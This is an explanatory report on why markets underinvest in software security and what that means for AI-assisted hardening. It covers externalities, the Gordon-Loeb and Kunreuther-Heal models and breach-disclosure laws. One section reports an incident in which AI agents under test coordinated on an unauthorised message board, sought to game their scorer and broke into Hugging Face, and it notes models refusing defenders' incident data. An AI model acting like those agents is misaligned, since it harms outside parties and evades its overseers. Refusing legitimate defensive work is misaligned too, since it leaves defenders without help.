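# Market underinvestment in security as a limit on hardening the world's software and infrastructure

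## Hardening, and the argument that markets will not pay for it

Software runs bank payments, hospital records, power grids and water treatment, and nearly all of it contains mistakes. A mistake that lets an attacker do something the owner did not permit is called a vulnerability. Hardening means making systems harder to break into by removing vulnerabilities, replacing unsafe code or closing access that outsiders should never have had. In 2026, AI systems began to find vulnerabilities far faster than people can, and they increasingly write the repairs as well. Some people who worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, hope defenders can use these tools to harden the world's software and infrastructure before such an AI can exploit the flaws.

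The economic objection to that hope is that the organisations that would have to pay for hardening will buy too little of it, because they bear only part of the losses insecurity causes. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) traces this idea to the security engineer Ross Anderson, who argued in 2001 that insecurity comes from perverse incentives at least as much as from technical weakness.

### The life of a flaw

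On 17 November 2026, users of Java, one of the world's most widely used programming languages, learned of a serious vulnerability that researchers named Java4Shell. It was in OpenJDK, the open-source version of the software that runs Java programs. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that a short string of letters could corrupt a server's memory and give an attacker control of the machine.

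*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a centre that helps researchers and companies handle vulnerability reports, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public notice and deployment. CERT/CC uses "remediation" only for preparing the fix, but here it means all the work of removing a known vulnerability, from confirming it to installing the fix.

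Two researchers at the security firm Calif, Quang Luong and Albert Yang, discovered Java4Shell with the help of AI. Calif paid for the staff time and computing used in the search. Reporting a flaw costs little by comparison. The finder writes it up and sends the report to the vendor, the company that sells the software or a product containing it. If several vendors share the flaw, a coordinator such as CERT/CC may send them the report.

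The vendor's engineers then confirm that the flaw is real, rank it against everything else in the queue, and write and test a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. For Java, this was done by Oracle, a large company with a paid security staff. Many open-source projects have no such company behind them, so the work falls to a maintainer, the person who looks after the project and decides which changes go in. Maintainers are often unpaid and do this work in their spare time. Writing the new code may be the smaller part of the job. Sistany also lists the expense of working out what else the change will affect, checking that it breaks nothing, adapting it to each older version still in use, and fitting it into a release schedule.

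Oracle released its patch on 17 November and rated the flaw's severity 8.1. That night the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, told organisations to install it at once. *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agency also asked them to search their software inventories for copies of Java bundled inside other companies' products.

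That request gives an idea of how much work remains after a patch exists. A patch protects users only once someone installs it. This is usually the job of the operator, the organisation that runs the software, such as a hospital, bank or water utility. The operator has to find every copy, and where Java came inside another vendor's product, it may have to wait for that vendor's update. It then has to test the change, because an update can bring down the system it was meant to protect. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier, 2026) gives this as the reason large organisations install patches late. Patching can also be expensive. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had found, in a year when the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000. It also lists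 outages in November, at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration among others, which suggest that hurried patching is breaking things.

So the finder pays for the search, the vendor or maintainer for the patch, and the operator for the installation. The people with the most to lose may not be in any of these groups. In *How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations* (Silverman, 2026), the technology executive John Walsh says a successful attack through Java4Shell could expose bank customers' information, interfere with clinical systems in hospitals or interrupt public services. In CERT/CC's scheme, patients and account holders are part of the public that receives the notice. They have no task and can't write or install the patch.

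### The hopeful argument

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, gives reasons to expect defenders to win. He is responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which companies build superhuman AI within a few years and, in the darker of two endings, a misaligned system kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. He argues that if technology moves that fast, defenders will benefit from it too.

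Buterin thinks the "endgame" in cybersecurity strongly favours defence. He grants that, in the short term, an attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug finder would find a great many bugs. But if comparable tools are openly available, software developers can add them to the automatic checks they already run on each change before releasing it. These tools could include an AI that hunts for bugs, or one that proves mathematically that the code does what its specification requires. The developer then finds each flaw before any attacker has seen the product. Schneier adds that this work accumulates, because once a defender has patched a flaw, no attacker can use it again.

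Buterin's direct evidence is thin. He cites a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code under the best security techniques, taken from a survey that an AI research tool compiled, and the spread of sandboxing, which runs programs in closed compartments so that a break-in to one does not spread to others. He says that he is more optimistic than most experts in the field and that the argument is speculative. Part of its force is conditional. If a hundred million superintelligent AIs could not produce sound code, he says, superintelligence would be much less powerful than *AI 2027* depicts.

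He also makes an economically important exception for components that are not critical to security. For these, he expects people to use the gains from better tools to write more code or cut development budgets, as they have done before, instead of raising the standard of security. He does not think this undermines his case, since it would not apply to the systems that keep people alive. But in practice, vendors and operators decide which components are critical when they set their own budgets. The makers of a general-purpose component such as Java cannot know which copies run a game and which run a hospital's records system.

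Buterin's mechanism also works best on unreleased code. Schneier is optimistic about new software but more doubtful about systems already in use. Many internet-connected devices have no security team to update them, and some cannot be patched. Industrial equipment in power grids, refineries and chemical plants tends to run on old software with the same problems.

### Whether the people in charge would do the work

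Buterin's critics mostly asked who would put the defensive technology in place, and did not dispute the technology itself. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, challenged him to write his own scenario and predicted that he would get stuck explaining who builds the defensive tools, who deploys them, and when. Kokotajlo's example was software to help people resist manipulation by AI, but the question applies equally to patches. In the same discussion Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI who had not yet read Buterin's essay, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that even a first disaster does not reliably lead to heavy spending on prevention, citing the aftermath of Covid-19.

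These examples come from outside software, which weakens them. Software has a working routine for finding and fixing flaws, and paid professionals worked on most of the steps for Java4Shell. If the routine breaks down, it will probably be where a vendor has lost interest in an old product or an operator has nobody to install the patch.

The law makes it hard for even a capable and well-meaning AI to do the job for them. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a basic asymmetry in which defensive AI has to stay within legal limits, while an attacking AI can ignore them. An AI that detects the Java flaw on a hospital's server generally has no right to enter the server and repair it, so the hospital has to make the repair or agree to it. Even the hospital may be unable to make the repair. Schneier points out that vendors currently control when security patches appear, and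 that letting customers patch the software themselves would require different licence agreements.

Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion of Buterin's essay, raised the separate worry that if the best AIs are all misaligned and allied with one another, defenders will get their tools from the same systems they fear, which could supply poor ones or none. The economic objection applies even if the tools are excellent and trustworthy.

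### The Hugging Face incident

Until July 2026, AIs that attack other people's systems without being told to appeared mostly in scenarios like *AI 2027*. That month OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gave each AI agent (a copy of a model that acts on its own over many steps) a program to exploit and a hidden piece of data to retrieve. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

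METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of the independent AI evaluator and a colleague from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents did not stay isolated but communicated on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and thought Hugging Face might hold clues. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway.

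According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 10 July an agent collected working Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the public internet. The next day agents used two previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face handled datasets to run commands on its servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. OpenAI's own alarms did not lead it to the activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

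A serious attack on a real company began without any person choosing the target, and the agents got in through exposed credentials and unrepaired code, both of which hardening fixes. The episode is much better evidence about the supply of attackers than about whether current systems would set out to harm people at large, because the agents were pursuing a test score with safeguards turned down.

Hugging Face had to clean up after the attack, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes closing the flaws, rebuilding the compromised machines, replacing credentials and hiring outside investigators. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. It used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would have taken people days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because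 their safety filters could not tell a defender from an intruder, so the company had to switch to a model it could run on its own machines.

### The argument in four premises

The underinvestment argument compares the value of hardening to the world with its value to whoever pays for it. Let *H* be the harm that a piece of hardening can be expected to prevent, *c* its cost, and *s* the share of the harm that would fall on the payer. The world gains from the work whenever *c* is less than *H*, but a payer who counts only its own losses will do it only when *c* is less than *s* × *H*. Work that costs more than *s* × *H* but less than *H* is therefore worth doing but does not get done.

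In a hypothetical case, a hospital must pay $50,000 for a repair that would prevent $400,000 of expected harm, but the hospital would bear only a tenth of that harm. It would save $40,000, less than the repair costs, so it declines, even though the repair would prevent harm worth eight times its price. If AI lowered the price to $30,000, the hospital would pay for the repair without any change in the law. Cheaper repairs therefore reduce underinvestment, though by how much is an empirical question.

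The argument runs as follows, with what would refute each premise.

1. Hardening is becoming technically feasible. This would be false if AI went on finding flaws but could not reliably repair them, or if developers added new flaws as fast as they removed old ones. Schneier is less confident about repair than about discovery, because a patch needs broader testing and understanding. Schneier, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, also warns against treating all vulnerabilities alike, since some are much easier than others to find, verify and patch. A failure here would be no comfort to the optimists. It would sink their hope for technical reasons, and the question of who pays would hardly matter.

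2. Those who must do the hardening do not bear most of the harm of insecurity. In the notation above, *s* is well below one half. Good evidence that vendors and operators lose more from attacks than their customers, patients and neighbours do, once lost sales, downtime, fines and lawsuits are counted, would refute this.

3. So important parts of the world's systems stay soft even when fixing them is cheap. "Important" has to mean systems whose failure would endanger many people, or which would give an attacker a way into such systems. The premise fails if costs fall so far that even a payer with a small stake finds the work worthwhile, or if vendors come to install patches automatically at no trouble to the operator. It also fails if Buterin is right about where the neglect will settle, and the soft remainder consists of things that an attacker gains little by breaking.

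4. Law and public money will not close the gap in time. The candidates are liability for the harm that insecure software causes, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which places security duties on companies that sell products containing software, procurement rules, and direct public funding. Evidence that these are already moving enough money and labour to the weakest vendors, maintainers and operators would refute the premise. So would a long delay before misaligned AI can attack at scale, and on that point Buterin and Kokotajlo agree: the more years there are, the more defence gets built.

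## Costs that fall on others: externalities and interdependent security

The second premise, that the people who must harden systems do not bear most of the harm from insecurity, is a claim about externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. For example, a factory that pollutes a river does not pay for the damage downstream, so it has no financial reason to prevent it. Security involves both kinds of externality, since careless operators expose other people to harm and careful ones protect people who paid nothing for it.

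*Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (Healey, Kaplan and McNeill, 2025) distinguishes costs that a single organisation causes from costs that build up out of many small lapses. Its example of the second kind is Mirai, a malicious program that took over hundreds of thousands of webcams and other internet-connected devices in October 2016. Teenage hackers used this network of captured devices, or "botnet", to disrupt large parts of the internet in North America. Owners might have kept Mirai out by changing the default passwords, and manufacturers might have done so by building in better security. But an infected webcam presumably still worked, and one fewer would have made no noticeable difference to the attack. Most people who lost access to websites had probably never dealt with the owners or the manufacturers.

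The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel in the United States, shows how a security failure at one organisation can harm many others. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, halted the company's operations. The attack led to emergency declarations in 17 states and disrupted supplies for millions of energy customers, including people who bought nothing from the company directly. Colonial had its own reason to pay for some security, since an idle pipeline earns little. The economic question is how much more it would have spent if it had also had to count everyone else's losses.

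### How much a firm will spend

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the standard model of how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information if it considers only its own financial gains and losses.

Let *L* be what the firm would lose in a breach. (Strictly, *L* is that loss multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks at all. The example below treats an attack as certain.) If the firm spends nothing more on security, the attack succeeds with probability *v*. Spending *z* dollars lowers the probability of a breach to

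*S* = *v* / (α*z* + 1)

where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. Each dollar helps, though less than the one before. The firm chooses *z* to make its total expected cost, *z* + *S* × *L*, as small as possible. That happens when one more dollar of security would save exactly one dollar of expected loss, which gives

*z*\* = (√(*v*α*L*) − 1) / α

If *v*α*L* is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing, because even the first dollar would not pay for itself.

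These illustrative numbers keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose *v* is 0.5, a breach would cost the firm $5 million (*L*), and α is 1/100,000 per dollar, so that the first $100,000 of spending halves the risk. Then *v*α*L* is 25, its square root is 5, and the firm spends $400,000, which cuts the chance of a breach from 50% to 10%.

Now suppose the breach would also do $15 million of harm to customers and bystanders, bringing the total loss to $20 million. In 2015, Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to cover losses borne by others, which here means using $20 million for *L*. The right amount to spend becomes $900,000, which would lower the chance of a breach to 5%. The additional $500,000 would save society $1 million in expected losses but the firm only $250,000, so the firm does not spend it.

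AI is most naturally modeled as a rise in α. The table shows the results if each dollar spent on security becomes ten times as effective, and then if attackers also improve, so that every attack on a system without further protection succeeds (*v* = 1).

| Case | Firm spends | Chance of breach | Best for society | Chance of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 0.5, old tools | $400,000 | 10% | $900,000 | 5% |
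| *v* = 0.5, tools ten times as effective | $148,000 | 3.2% | $306,000 | 1.6% |
| *v* = 1, tools ten times as effective | $214,000 | 4.5% | $437,000 | 2.2% |

Breaches become much rarer, even against the stronger attacker, but in each row the firm tolerates twice the risk it should. At the firm's chosen level of spending, the chance of a breach is √(*v* / (α*L*)), so when society's loss is four times the firm's, the firm's risk is √4 = 2 times too high, whatever the values of *v* and α. More generally, if the firm bears a share *s* of the harm, its risk is 1/√*s* times the right level, so a firm that bore a hundredth of the harm would leave the risk ten times too high.

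The firm also cuts its security budget by more than half when the tools improve. Buterin expected people to reduce spending in this way on components that are not critical to security. In this version of the model, any firm that was already spending a fair amount reduces its spending, whether or not the component is critical.

Whether the two-to-one gap is alarming depends on the threat. Better tools make underinvestment less serious when it is measured in money. With the old tools, the firm's choice costs society $500,000 more than the best choice, counting both security spending and expected losses. With the better tools, the excess is about $158,000, or $224,000 against the stronger attacker. This seems the right measure for ordinary crime, and it supports the optimists. An attacker that tries every system in a country will care more about how many it can enter. In the last row of the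 table, it would break into about 447 of 10,000 organisations like this one, compared with 224 if they had all spent the best amount for society. Either number may be enough for an attacker that needs to enter only a few systems.

### The 37% rule and its limits

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is a ceiling on security spending. For two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, one of which includes the formula above, they found that a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect with no further security. For the formula above, the maximum is 25%, and the firm in the example spends 16%. The ceiling is based only on the firm's own losses, so a firm that obeyed it could still be spending far too little from everyone else's point of view.

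The rule also does not always hold. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for every reasonable curve, and Kjell Hausken found the first exceptions using curves of a different shape. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, then constructed cases within the original assumptions where the best level of spending approaches 50% of the expected loss, and cases close to 100% when one technical condition is relaxed. Willemson started from threats that a firm can remove completely for a fixed sum, whereas in Gordon and Loeb's curves some risk always remains. Installing a patch is closer to Willemson's case, at least for the one vulnerability it removes.

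Gordon and Loeb's second family of curves is more worrying for old infrastructure, because in it very vulnerable systems are extremely expensive to protect. With a potential loss of $400,000 and the same α as in the first row of the table, the firm spends money only if *v* is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the system is already safe enough, and above it a modest sum achieves so little that the owner does better to spend nothing. If ageing industrial equipment behaves like this, its owners may be acting in their own interest when they leave the most vulnerable systems unprotected. Cheaper tools would widen the range worth protecting.

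Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model to cover national assets or catastrophic losses, which excludes some of the systems that matter most here. They assume that a firm judges a risk only by its expected loss, and they note that this becomes unrealistic when the possible loss is immense. A risk-averse decision-maker would want to spend more, so the worked example probably understates what society should spend on a system whose failure could kill many people.

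### When one operator's safety depends on another's

In the Gordon–Loeb model, a firm can reduce its own risk by spending on security, but in a connected system part of the risk comes from other people's choices. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied this problem first for airline baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta and transferred at Frankfurt and then London Heathrow, neither of which inspected it.

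Their numerical example has two identical airlines, each of which can pay 185 for a screening system. An airline without one has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in a bag that it checked in itself. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a 10% chance that a transferred bag brings a bomb aboard, and screening one's own passengers does nothing about that. The expected costs are then:

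- If both airlines screen, each pays 185.
- If only one screens, it pays 185 and expects to lose another 100 to the other's bags, 285 in all. The airline that does not screen expects to lose 200.
- If neither screens, each expects to lose 280.

If an airline expects the other to screen, it will screen too, because its expected cost is 185 with screening and 200 without. If it expects the other not to screen, it won't screen either, because screening would raise its expected cost from 280 to 285. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither airline can gain by changing its choice alone, but both airlines would prefer the one in which they both screen. If screening costs between 200 and 280, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither airline screens whatever the other does and both end up worse off than if both had screened.

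Computer networks are a harder case because one infected computer can infect all the others, whereas a bomb can explode only once. Kunreuther and Heal calculate the price below which an owner would pay for protection even if nobody else did. With the numbers above, that price is 180 for two computers. Their formula gives about 77 for ten computers and about 1 for fifty, and the price approaches zero as the network grows. The owner of the only protected computer in a large network gains very little from protecting it, because an infection will almost certainly arrive from another one.

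This limits what falling prices can do by themselves. If AI brings the cost of protection down from 185 to 150, both operators will protect themselves whatever each expects the other to do. In a large network of unprotected machines, the same price cut may not lead anyone to invest. But the equilibrium in which everyone invests still exists, and Kunreuther and Heal point out that once enough members have invested, the rest will want to follow. A rule or an industry agreement that made everyone invest together could leave every member better off, including those who would have refused to go first. How well this describes a real hospital or power company depends on how easily an intruder can move between organisations, and an operator can make that harder by walling off its own network.

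### An attacker that chooses its target

Kunreuther and Heal treat the probability of an attack as fixed, as Gordon and Loeb do. A capable attacker will look around first. Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley, offers a useful way to think about this. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, describes three ways in which the safety of a group can depend on the efforts of its members, using the walls of a city:

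- **Total effort.** The strength of the wall depends on the sum of the builders' work.
- **Weakest link.** The wall is only as good as its lowest point.
- **Best shot.** The city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

In Varian's model, when security depends on total effort, the member with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free-ride, a familiar complaint about open-source software. That member does too little because it ignores the benefit to the rest. The same happens under best shot, where security depends on the highest individual effort. Under weakest link, where it depends on the lowest, the member with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, since nobody benefits from doing more than that member does.

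Varian also finds that when members' costs differ, larger groups are more reliable under total effort, because a new member might have the lowest costs, and less reliable under weakest link, because a new member might have the highest. If all the members are identical, the weakest-link problem can disappear, and private choices can match the social optimum. The problem arises in groups of unequal parties, such as a large bank and a small clinic that share a supplier.

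The weakest-link model naturally describes a connected system whose attacker can search for the easiest way in. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only a few openings, and the company's other defences did not keep them out. When systems are separate, as with two towns' water utilities, breaking into one does not automatically open the other. An attacker seeking nationwide damage would therefore care about the number of poorly defended utilities, which is closer to the total-effort model. Where a backup can take over, the best-protected copy may be enough. Infrastructure seems to be a mixture of these cases, and weakest link is the reasonable assumption wherever one foothold leads to many systems or one failure is intolerable.

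Externalities also matter in Varian's short treatment of adversaries, where each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the defender's ratio is higher, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacks continue. Suppose, for illustration, that effort costs both sides 1, that success is worth 10 to the attacker, and that safety is worth 5 to the firm but 20 to society. The firm's ratio is 0.2 and the attacker's is 0.1, so the attacks continue. A defender that counted society's whole benefit would have a ratio of 0.05, and the attacker would give up. If AI cut both sides' costs tenfold, neither outcome would change.

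When attackers choose their targets, the externality can also reverse, so that one firm's security spending harms others. If a bank's visible defences send criminals to the bank next door, banks as a group may spend too much on outdoing one another. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extend the Gordon–Loeb model to include such diverted attacks. Kunreuther and Heal give the opposite example of LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so it also benefits owners who never bought one.

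Diversion probably matters less for the threat considered here. A gang with limited staff has to choose between two banks, but an AI that can run many copies of itself may be able to attack both. A patch to a shared component also helps every operator that installs it, so it does not simply divert the attacker to another user of the same software.

### What breaches cost the firms themselves

The models take the firm's own loss as given. Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at the nonprofit research organisation RAND, made the best-known attempt to measure it. According to Carrier Management (2016), he used a private dataset of 12,000 cyber incidents compiled by the company Advisen. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) puts the typical cost of a breach at about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year.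 Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. Romanosky commented that a breach may be bad for its victims without changing how a company behaves, since companies act to minimise their own costs.

Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, concluded that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches. We would expect this if the second premise were true, but the premise also requires that breaches do significant harm to outsiders. If a typical breach costs outsiders even less than it costs the firm, low spending is correct. Romanosky's paper suggests that public concern may be excessive given the modest financial impact on firms, but that impact excludes harm to anyone else.

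Other estimates of the private cost are much higher. Carrier Management contrasts Romanosky's figure with the Ponemon Institute's 2014 estimate of $3.5 million per data breach, which came from a survey of 314 companies in ten countries. The estimates may differ partly because a survey of selected companies can easily miss the many small incidents in a large dataset. Both also predate the most destructive attacks, and the cost of a typical incident is a poor guide to the cost of those.

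NotPetya spread in 2017 through an update to a popular accounting program. Khalid, in *Using Economic Theory to Dissect Cyber Espionage*, recounts how it halted port operations at the shipping company Maersk and cut the drug maker Merck off from critical manufacturing systems. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Large operators bore much of that cost themselves, which gives them a strong reason to prepare for the next attack. But the accounting program's vendor could hardly have lost that much, since no court can make a company pay more than it has.

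### The objection that an externality is not a market failure

Insecurity can harm people who had no say in it, but *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (Dourado 2012) argues that it does not follow that markets provide too little security. The paper, published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, defines a market failure as a trade that would leave someone better off and nobody worse off but does not happen, so an externality can exist without a market failure.

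Part of the argument comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops. If the damage exceeds the price of a fence and the two can bargain easily, the farmer will pay for the fence even if the rancher is not legally responsible. The economist Steven Cheung found that farmers routinely paid beekeepers for pollination, which economists had cited as a standard market failure. Where contracts are impractical, informal pressure may work instead. Dourado points to security staff at internet providers, who know one another, pass on reports of infected machines and expect each other to act.

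These arrangements depend on a limited number of parties, such as internet providers, who can find each other beforehand and expect to deal with each other again. Hospital patients cannot bargain with the makers of every component in the hospital's computers, and the people cut off by Mirai could not have located several hundred thousand webcam owners. For botnets, Dourado argues that the target may be able to avoid the harm most cheaply. A Georgian newspaper under attack from Russia in 2008 moved to Blogger, which runs on Google's much sturdier infrastructure. Moving worked for the newspaper, but providers' norms and sturdier hosting did not prevent Mirai from disrupting large parts of the internet at once four years after Dourado's paper.

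Dourado's other main argument concerns the effect of spending one more dollar on security. Infrastructure companies would lose enormous sums in a major disruption, so they have strong reasons to take precautions anyway. If those precautions already deliver nearly all the public benefit, another dollar would do little for anyone, and the externality, which Dourado calls "inframarginal", no longer matters. Dourado's evidence includes surveys in which executives rank security highly and an estimate by Kevin Soo Hoo that firms invest too much in it.

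The surveys show that firms care about security, but they cannot show whether firms care enough. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the externality is large at the margin because the last dollar the firm spends saves the firm one dollar and society four. But that result assumes that more spending always buys more safety, which Dourado questions. He finds few specific examples of worthwhile precautions that infrastructure firms neglect. If they do underinvest, he suspects it is because they do not know what else would help.

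This challenge was fair in 2012 but is weaker now that AI tools can find the flaws. Once an operator has a list of vulnerabilities and a patch for each, ignorance explains less of the failure to repair them, and weak incentives or a shortage of money and staff become more likely explanations. Bank of America's hiring spree for patching fits Dourado's view well, since a large bank has much of its own to lose, but small hospitals and water utilities are a harder test of that view.

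Dourado also concedes that regulated public utilities may underinvest in security, because price regulation can distort their spending. He would call this a government failure. The label makes little difference to people who depend on the power supply, and utilities are among the systems where weak security would be most dangerous.

### How thin the evidence is

Governments have largely accepted the theory. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) stated that externalities "may lead to rational underinvestment" by private firms. Healey and colleagues believe the market failures are real but complain that the literature consists mostly of anecdotes and examples, which is too little evidence to support the policies based on it. They quote Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, who said there was little good understanding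 of the gap (which *s* is meant to capture) between the risk a business has reason to reduce and the risk society needs it to reduce.

Some researchers have begun to fill this gap. Farrow and Szanton used legal cases to estimate the rough size of external effects, although such cases are an uneven sample because they cover only harms that somebody could trace and thought worth suing over. Athey, Gandal and Moore, in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, offer a framework to explain the "disconnect" between widespread agreement that catastrophic cyber risk is serious and the limited action that firms and governments take.

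There is also some experimental evidence for the assumption that people do more security work when they are rewarded for it. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) divided 84 software students into 14 teams and gave some teams bonus points based on the results of automated security scanners. Those teams produced code with significantly fewer flagged problems per line than teams graded under an otherwise identical scheme. However, students working for marks differ greatly from a vendor's engineers, and scanner warnings are only a rough substitute for exploitable vulnerabilities. The experiment also did not measure how much of the harm from a breach falls on others.

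Healey and colleagues want US agencies to have their economists study each infrastructure sector separately before writing or repealing rules. They think regulation may already have gone too far in some sectors. They single out water and wastewater as possibly needing updated rules, perhaps tied to new federal funding.

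## Security that buyers cannot see: information asymmetry

Even an operator that bore all the harm from a break-in would have trouble buying secure software, because it cannot easily tell which software is secure. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a deal knows something about quality that the other cannot see. It gives vendors a second reason to underinvest in hardening. If buyers just lack information, a government could require vendors to supply it, which would be a milder remedy than making them pay for damage.

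### The market for lemons

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Anderson applied the idea to software in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagines 100 good cars ("plums") worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each, where only the sellers know which are which.

1. A buyer has an even chance of getting either kind, so the price starts at the average, $2,000.
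2. Nobody will part with a $3,000 car for $2,000, so the owners of plums withdraw and only lemons remain on sale.
3. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000.

Nobody sells a plum, although some buyers would have paid a fair price for one.

A software vendor, unlike the owner of a used car, decides how good its product will be. Suppose better security would cost the vendor $20 per copy and save each buyer $60 in expected losses. If buyers could see the difference, the vendor could charge $40 more for the secure version and both sides would gain. If they can't, they will pay the same for either version, and the vendor earns $20 less on every copy it makes secure.

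Healey and colleagues think that even an expert customer, such as a company's chief information security officer, has no easy way to check whether a product is secure, so buyers choose on price and producers leave out protection that nobody will pay for. Anderson adds that the person choosing a product may not suffer when it fails. Managers often buy products they know to be poor from big-name suppliers, because that choice is least likely to get them fired.

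### When an informed buyer still buys the insecure product

Hidden quality and externalities both leave software less secure than it should be, but they are different problems. Anderson illustrates the difference with an example from Varian. A computer user might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect their own machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals using that machine to attack Amazon or Microsoft. The user may know exactly what each product does, but the second protects someone else.

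Suppose every webcam of the kind Mirai captured carried an honest label, and a shopper could choose between a secure model for $40 and an otherwise equally good one for $30 that was likely to end up in a botnet. Many shoppers would still buy the cheaper one, because someone else would suffer the attack. When a program's failure destroys only its owner's files, there is no such externality, but the owner may still buy a bad program because they cannot tell it from a good one.

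A hospital's records system has both problems, because the hospital cannot see the system's flaws and patients bear part of the harm. A label could correct the hospital's estimate of the harm at stake (*H*) but would not change the share of that harm that the hospital bears (*s*).

Anderson also describes a cause of insecurity that would remain even if buyers could judge a product's security. Software becomes more valuable as more people use it, and switching is expensive, so the first product to win a large following can keep it for years. He sums up the resulting strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A platform such as Windows also had to attract developers, and strict security makes their work harder. A well-informed customer might still choose the insecure platform because the programs they need run on it. Security labels would help less in such a market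 than in one where buyers can easily switch.

### What happens when flaws become public

Buyers who cannot see flaws in advance may still punish a vendor when the flaws come to light. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal looked for signs of this in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* by comparing vendors' share prices around the announcement of a flaw with what movements in the wider market would predict. The shares fell by about 0.6% on average, and they fell no less when the vendor announced the flaw itself than when a third party did.

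Investors evidently expected flaws to cost vendors money. But the fall in share price does not show that vendors went on to write safer code. So many flaws now become public that another announcement is unlikely to draw as much attention.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang found that making a flaw public made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is good evidence that publicity can speed up repair, but it cannot put pressure on a vendor over a flaw that only the vendor knows about.

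### Breach-notification laws

Governments have experimented most with a different kind of disclosure, the notification of data breaches. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell customers when someone gained unauthorised access to their personal data, and by 2018 every US state had a similar law. Legislators hoped that the people affected would protect themselves, and that embarrassment and lost business would make companies more careful. Lost business would raise *s*, since a company that loses customers after a breach bears more of the harm.

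States adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, which let Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) test the laws' effect in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* They compared complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, before and after states adopted a law, using data from 2002 to 2009. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. The estimate rose as the data grew. Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported 2% from an early version whose data ended in 2007. A later draft gave 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%.

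In that draft, Romanosky and colleagues found that stricter laws did no better than weaker ones. They could not observe whether the improvement came from companies or their customers, but customers seem to have done little. In one survey, 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored their notification letters. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people offered free credit monitoring accepted it.

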